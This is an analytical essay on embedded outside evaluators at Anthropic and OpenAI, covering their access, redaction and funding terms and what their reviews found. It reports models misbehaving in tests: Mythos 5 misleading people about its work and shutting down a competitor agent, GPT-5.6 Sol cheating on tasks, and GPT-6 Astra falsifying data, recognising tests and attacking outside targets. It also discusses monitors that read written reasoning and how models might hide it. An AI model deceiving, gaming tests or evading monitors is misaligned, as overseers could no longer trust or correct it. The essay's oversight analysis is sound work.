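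When OpenAI signed up four outside assessors on 16 November, it presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord, the weaker promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which the new terms did not meet. Many researchers had the same complaint, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

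### Which motives fit the record?

There is decent evidence that Amodei's concern is sincere. He asked the US Senate for regulation in 2023, long before the breach or the listing. He has also made costly choices, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. And he wrote that similar, though less severe, incidents had happened at Anthropic, which he would not have needed to do if he only wanted to embarrass OpenAI.

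Anthropic's conduct after the essay is less flattering. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei had renounced it. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted. Anthropic replied that the two people's account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text. Both companies worried about trade secrets. The concern is real, but Amodei could have foreseen it when he made the promise.

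*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a longer list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. It includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, which Amodei says frightens him. That doesn't prove he is insincere. He admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he also believes that a leading company has the most influence over its rivals' behaviour. A leader with that belief can justify almost any amount of racing, so we can infer little from his sincerity about when Anthropic would hold back.

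Fear of regulation explains the accord better than it explains Anthropic's offer. Maxwell and colleagues would expect companies to jointly agree to the least restraint that would prevent a law, and the accord looks like a safety law without penalties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes it as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation" while protecting the public. Trump was resisting new safety rules, so no strict federal law was close. But the June withdrawal had shown that officials could take a model off the market without such a law, and public alarm was spreading on both the left and the right, from Bernie Sanders to Tucker Carlson.

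Anthropic was asking for a law, which suggests it wasn't trying to prevent one. Amodei had already complained about the slowness of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which appeared before the June withdrawal, so the withdrawal can't be why he came to favour regulation. In November he added that states should mostly remain free to go further than any federal law. Yet Anthropic had also given Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. Anthropic may have sincerely wanted regulation while also wanting to write the rules itself.

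The timing fits the stock-market explanation. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed confidential papers for a listing when the essay came out, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors might pay more for a company whose agents are less likely to get it sued. But telling them that the product should improve more slowly seems unlikely to raise the share price, unless the warnings also advertise how powerful the product is. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions "marketing ploy" as one of the readings in circulation. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the warning doesn't settle the matter, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

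OpenAI made the same pledge on the same day, and later that month Altman delayed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it too had investors to reassure. High valuations also give both companies more secrets to protect, so they may explain the restrictions on evaluators better than they explain the decision to invite them.

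Amodei openly describes using recruitment to influence other companies. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. thezvi suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Altman's pledge came within hours, before any candidate could have turned OpenAI down over evaluators, though he may have expected that some would. He also had a more immediate reason, because OpenAI's agents had caused the summer's worst incident and people would have wondered what OpenAI was hiding if only its main rival had let evaluators in.

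Existing employees probably mattered too. In thezvi's figures, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the July letter by the evening it came out, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Anthropic, with the highest share of signers, also made the boldest offer. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 267 anonymous names among 1,134 that day, which may mean that some signers feared their employers' reaction. But Anthropic's leaders signed too, and the letter was addressed to the government, not to them. Coxon's resignation may have hurried the essay. Anthropic seems to have acted in haste, because it announced embedded evaluators before it had settled what they could see or publish.

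Raising rivals' costs is the weakest of the six explanations for the original offer. If evaluators cost a company $20 million a year in fees, staff time and delays, that would be 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $100 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Small developers have reason to worry about rules made without them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes their unhappiness in August, when the White House met the largest companies about a framework it did not publish. But Anthropic's main competitors can easily afford evaluators, and Anthropic took on the cost before it knew whether anyone would follow. The explanation would be much stronger if Anthropic lobbied for a law that covered small companies too.

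The record is not enough to distinguish Amodei's own concern from pressure by his staff, because he signed their letter and hired many of them for sharing his views. Nor is it enough to distinguish concern from recruitment, because a worried founder would make the same promise as one trying to attract worried researchers. The influence of investors is just as hard to isolate, because the breach, the resignation and the listing all fell within about four months. As Amodei has pointed out, somebody could suggest an ulterior motive for every costly decision on his list. Now that Anthropic has sold its shares, any cut in the evaluators' access would support the investor explanation, particularly if its staff and Congress were still pressing for more access.

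## What may outside evaluators see, publish and stop?

Anthropic published terms for its evaluators on 15 October, nearly five weeks after Amodei promised them access, and OpenAI published its own a month later. The terms differ most on whom evaluators may talk to and how much of their evidence they may publish. Neither company is reported to give evaluators the power to stop a release.

### Anthropic's three tiers

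Anthropic can't publish everything it knows about the safety of its models. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company will instead show this information to evaluators, who will give the public their evidence and conclusions. Reuters describes three tiers of access:

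1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
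3. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access. In October METR was the only one, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

SecureBio's own rule is to keep control of the analysis and writing in its public reports. Together with the first-tier terms, this suggests that Anthropic could block a SecureBio report but not rewrite it.

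The six METR employees can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information, or the models' architecture, meaning the basic design of the neural network.

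Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share even the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. So Anthropic decides when METR needs to see it. METR may rarely need to, but a new architecture could matter a lot if it let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, because monitors often work by reading the written reasoning.

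METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These rights are strong on paper, but much depends on what the categories cover.

In return, METR's team has signed binding agreements and works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing. That lowers the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people who could catch the team's mistakes.

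### A study with most of its evidence removed

METR was already working on a separate study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

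Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it used that right heavily. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment discloses this and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

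Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what is driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost any detailed evidence of fast progress, and hiding that evidence also helps Anthropic against its competitors.

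McCandlish added that the study began before the embedded evaluators arrived and is separate from them, so the redactions don't break the October terms. The redactions may still give some idea of what those terms permit. Anthropic gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the predefined categories cover those subjects, METR might have to omit much of the same evidence next time.

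In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained in September why this matters. Cotra points out that a financial auditor can give a short opinion because it rests on accepted rules, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Two competent evaluators could study the same evidence and disagree, and a reader who saw only their conclusions could not choose between them.

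### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and the devices it lent them stayed on the premises.

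The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike METR in its study at Anthropic, they had no independent right to disclose the redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything, or how important it was. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

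A separate team of three, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Evaluators can miss things on such a short visit even if the company withholds nothing.

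### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The most detailed terms are Apollo's. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against the company's controls. thezvi quotes the four claims they will assess:

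- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into it.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will see relevant code and data, and it can question versions of the models saved partway through training. It will also see records of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, creates a security risk or is intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely for being unfavourable.

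OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Any follow-up on confidential information must go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

Apollo will publish two reports. It can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week to meet a deadline. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can publish it. If the week falls outside the agreed period, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

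This rule has some merit, since the engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But OpenAI has most reason to decline when a statement is both true and embarrassing. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm things in writing, but under American auditing standards an auditor cannot give a clean opinion if a manager refuses. Apollo's terms contain no comparable penalty for OpenAI.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but in November they were still discussing what it would cover.

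Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. It can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also cover how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will use its own software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right, because Goodfire will help fix the models it examines.

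### The terms side by side

The White House accord commits Google, Meta and xAI to using an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't specify the terms. Google and Meta had also joined METR's pilot in February and March 2026. METR reports that each participant gave it access to the company's most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. None of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

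The table compares the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Scope and access | Length | Publication | Redaction | Payment | Reported power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; staff and internal tools, but no customer data, privileged information or architecture | Unclear | No approval needed | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may criticise redactions | None | None |
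| METR, study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Main conclusions freely | Any non-public information; METR could disclose that redactions existed | None, but free use of models | None |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Needs approval | Covered by the approval rule | Unclear | None |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards; less access than METR | Investment planned over five years | More limited than METR's | Unclear | Anthropic pays | None |
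| METR and Redwood, summer pilot at OpenAI | Agent monitoring; code, documents and some staff | 3 weeks | Broad summary only | Sensitive information; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | None for METR; unclear for Redwood | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Subversion of controls; agreed models, periods and staff | 4 months | Two reports; staff statements need attestation or independent proof | Confidential information, including evidence, but not for being unfavourable | Unclear | None |
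| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; second assessment under discussion | Unclear | Independent, within agreed scope | Confidential information | None | None |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | 6 weeks, with about 8 more planned for 2027 | Nothing on internal-only models | Confidential information | Unclear | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information | Unclear | None |

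### Does OpenAI offer employee-like access?

"Employee-like access" has no agreed definition, but METR described its ideal in October. An outside researcher would have about as much access to infrastructure and code, including the code for training models, as an employee studying similar questions. METR also wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

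OpenAI's terms fall well short of this. thezvi points out that the assessors can't read staff Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. An employee who noticed something strange in one project could ask around and follow it into another, but Apollo can't if the second project lies outside its agreed claims, models and periods.

OpenAI's wording is more modest than Altman's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", based on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI says this is enough for assessors to find failures it had not anticipated. It calls the agreements a first phase and says that, because the industry has no standard rules yet, it has had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

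That concern about security has some basis. Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and hackers can target outsiders. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The new agreements also improve on OpenAI's earlier use of outside testers. Before the release of GPT-4 and GPT-5, those testers mostly examined what the models could do, whereas the new assessors will examine how OpenAI trains and uses models internally.

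Still, Anthropic has many of the same secrets and gave METR much broader access a month earlier, so security alone doesn't explain the difference. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessors' teams and sets different terms for each group. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who compiled the complaints about Anthropic, thinks METR's scope is extremely narrow but the four projects are reasonable if better ones follow.

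The most serious omission may be a check on whether OpenAI follows its stated practices. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators so that someone could check this kind of compliance. As thezvi notes, none of OpenAI's four projects does so, although the second Transluce assessment would come closer. The agreements probably satisfy the accord, but not Altman's pledge.

### Three dismissals

In October, between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. A spokesperson said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

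Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account. It said working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work, and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

Both explanations could be true, because an employee could break a rule about confidential information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking, because staff who don't know exactly what they're allowed to say will tend to say much less than the rules permit. Under the November terms, employees at least know which conversations the company has approved, though OpenAI may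 not select an employee who has bad news.

All three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and thezvi reports that they think the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during that last week at the company, and says colleagues had no good answer when asked why this was necessary, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access. The three have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint.

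### Who pays the evaluators?

METR takes no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists METR's donors as individuals, philanthropies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a developer can't threaten METR's payroll.

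A developer can threaten METR's access, though. METR acknowledges that companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they meter the use of their models. It could presumably buy tokens, but it can't buy permission to work inside a company. If a harsh report annoyed Anthropic, the company might not renew the arrangement, and METR would lose much of what makes its work valuable. Working with several developers gives METR some protection against this.

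SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but it refuses any funding that depends on the results and discloses in each public report whether it was paid.

Accenture, the consulting company, has much closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Press reports conflict on a $1 billion figure. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, for a total of at least $2 billion. This money is an expected investment in the field, not a fee that Anthropic has agreed to pay Accenture.

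Anthropic will pay for the evaluations, however. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer money from a shared pool or a government, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it earns money by helping other organisations adopt AI. A damning report on Claude could therefore upset a supplier and put off some of Accenture's clients.

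Anthropic's October rules require evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. Accenture as a whole may well meet that requirement. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue. But Arthur Andersen's Houston partners depended on Enron even though it provided less than 1% of the firm's revenue. Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads Accenture's work for Anthropic, could come to depend on Anthropic in the same way.

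The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI could make another offer.

Twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum have published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. One of its conditions is that developers rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members don't meet that standard. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of which are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.

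One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who runs the forum member Guidelight. Hedley once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a philanthropy linked to the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors paid for the groups that inspected those companies.

The oil comparison isn't quite fair. Many of these donors give money because they think AI is dangerous, so an evaluator who wanted to please them might exaggerate the risks. Bak-Coleman also gives no example of an evaluator softening a report for a donor. Evaluators with relevant experience will often have worked at an AI company, though shared backgrounds could still lead them to overlook the same things or be too patient with former colleagues.

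METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires staff to write down any potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment much less. By that test, METR's donors look like a smaller problem than Accenture's dealings with Anthropic. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of these evaluators. Anthropic also pays Accenture, which puts Accenture in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat. The plants there chose and paid their auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal.

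## What have outside reviews of AI developers achieved?

AI evaluators have reported bad news more readily than Gujarat's auditors did. Bad news can inform the public, and it can lead a developer to correct an error or to delay or reverse a decision. There is good public evidence of corrections and disclosures, but none that an outside evaluator has delayed or reversed a model's release.

### A mistake in Anthropic's pilot report

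*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the training data of its successors. The argument relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

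Anthropic asked METR to criticise the argument in its sabotage risk report, a narrower job than assessing the risk from scratch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR saw, including the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts. This matters because a model penalised for this may keep having the thoughts but stop writing them down.

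Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published some information about the problem. This is the clearest known case of an outside reviewer leading an AI company to find its own mistake.

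METR's list of significant issues fell from six to three over about nine weeks of drafts. METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without stating them explicitly, that Anthropic trusted its alignment tests too much, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research. But METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

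METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. To catch any misrepresentation, it wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown. METR warned that it had taken many statements on trust and that the process would not withstand a developer trying to game it. A less honest company could have stuck to its first answer about training, and METR might not have found out.

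### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In March METR (2026) reviewed a similar sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak and identified some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. Anthropic revised the report within three weeks. METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is a sensible use of the evidence, but it means the safety argument relied partly on the model's release, when one might expect the argument to come before the release.

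METR's next review was harsher. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating scientific research. By then the models were too good for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

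Five people gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the company on that evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount, and wrote an updated review on that basis. In that review METR still calls the evidence inadequate, because rewording one sentence does not improve the survey.

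METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically long before it replaced every researcher. Its own study of Anthropic that autumn supports this. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current speedup to AI, even though employees said AI was mainly assisting them and not yet doing research by itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

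### METR's doubts in October

In August Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that the reasons included how Anthropic's Mythos 5 model behaved in controlled tests. The model gave misleading impressions of the quality of its work and, in an experiment with several agents, shut down a competitor.

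METR's review of this assessment came out on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do more harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

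METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in four reviews over twelve months, but it found the supporting argument mostly adequate in the first and far from adequate in the last. The reviews covered different models and risks, so this isn't a clean trend. In a heading, thezvi described the October review as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that risk was low, and that description would also fit the two reviews before it.

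It is unclear how Anthropic responded to the October review, and there is no public sign that the review changed any of the company's plans. Anthropic had announced METR's employee-level access five days before the review appeared, so that was not a response.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which found that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, used a different method. METR assessed each company over four weeks in February and March 2026, whether or not the company was about to release anything, so the assessment could cover models that only the company's own staff were using. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then approved the confidential facts METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report itself.

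METR made some large concessions to carry out its review. Any company could leave without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced these choices.

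METR stands by its conclusions. The pressures it describes would all tend to suppress bad news, so they give little reason to doubt the bad news it published, but they make it harder to assume that METR saw nothing worse. METR doesn't mention any company changing its practices because of the exercise, though the private reports may have led to changes that aren't public. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026.

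### Tests that did not give an answer

In June METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR uses a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

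The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

- If cheating counts as failure, Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours.
- If METR leaves those attempts out, it is 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, far beyond what the test can reliably measure.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it had to base this on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied. Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates the public release to 9 July, 13 days after METR published.

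METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI had noticed and reported it, so the company would probably have noticed something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if a later model behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves evaluators unsure whether good behaviour should reassure them.

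Apollo had faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic also released. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo's finding that the model showed no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but that its outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could learn little without substantial further experiments.

### Did OpenAI release Astra without knowing whether it was safe?

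OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved much better than Sol in several tests. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is partly right when she says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, includes a statement from Apollo, an outside tester that had three days to test a near-final version. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning often showed that it knew it was being tested, including in about half of samples at the highest effort setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment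 or misalignment".

Apollo was therefore saying that its tests had settled little about alignment, which is only one part of safety. It did not call Astra unsafe, and nothing in the card suggests it advised against release.

The other outside team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, did reach some conclusions. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It sometimes invented false identities to get malicious code accepted into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The institute couldn't yet tell to what extent Astra made these attacks because it suspected it was in a simulation.

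The institute also looked for sabotage of AI safety research and found none. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had already published the test methods in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and applied them to four earlier models, so other researchers can examine how the institute reached this result.

OpenAI justified the release mainly by comparing Astra with Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That is an improvement, but METR had just found that Sol cheated at a record rate, so being better than Sol doesn't make a model safe enough. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the card, stating that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

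Rodriguez's claim captures Apollo's main point fairly but is too broad. One of two outside teams said its alignment results were not very informative, and OpenAI published that statement the same day it released the model. David Robinson, who led the card's writing, resigned about a month later. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In November OpenAI agreed to give Apollo four months for its next project, which should at least give it enough time.

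### What changed as a result

Outside testing has led to corrections in products as well as reports. OpenAI says it had people inside and outside the company try to get around the safeguards on Astra, a model it was already planning to release, and then fixed the weaknesses they found.

Disclosure is probably the larger effect of outside reviews. Without METR, the public would have had no independent account of the agents inside four companies, and would still think that all 16 Anthropic employees surveyed had answered the question. Evaluators also disclosed some findings that were unwelcome to the companies, such as Sol's cheating and Astra's simulated attacks.

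Companies have also paused training or held back models, but apparently because of what they found themselves. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more tests. Neither that report nor Amodei's account of why Anthropic held back Mythos mentions an outside evaluator.

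There is no documented case of an evaluator getting a company to reverse a decision. METR lists 12 reports on models it evaluated in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, and none is known to have stopped a release. Anthropic did withdraw two models in June 2026, but the US government forced it to.

Timing explains part of this. METR's four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered models already in use, at least inside the company, so they came too late to prevent that use. The tests of Sol and Astra came before release, but METR couldn't get a reliable measurement and Apollo had only three days.

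The public record probably understates what evaluators have achieved, though nobody can say by how much. A company that expects a reviewer may fix a problem before anyone else sees it, and a confidentiality agreement could keep a delay secret.

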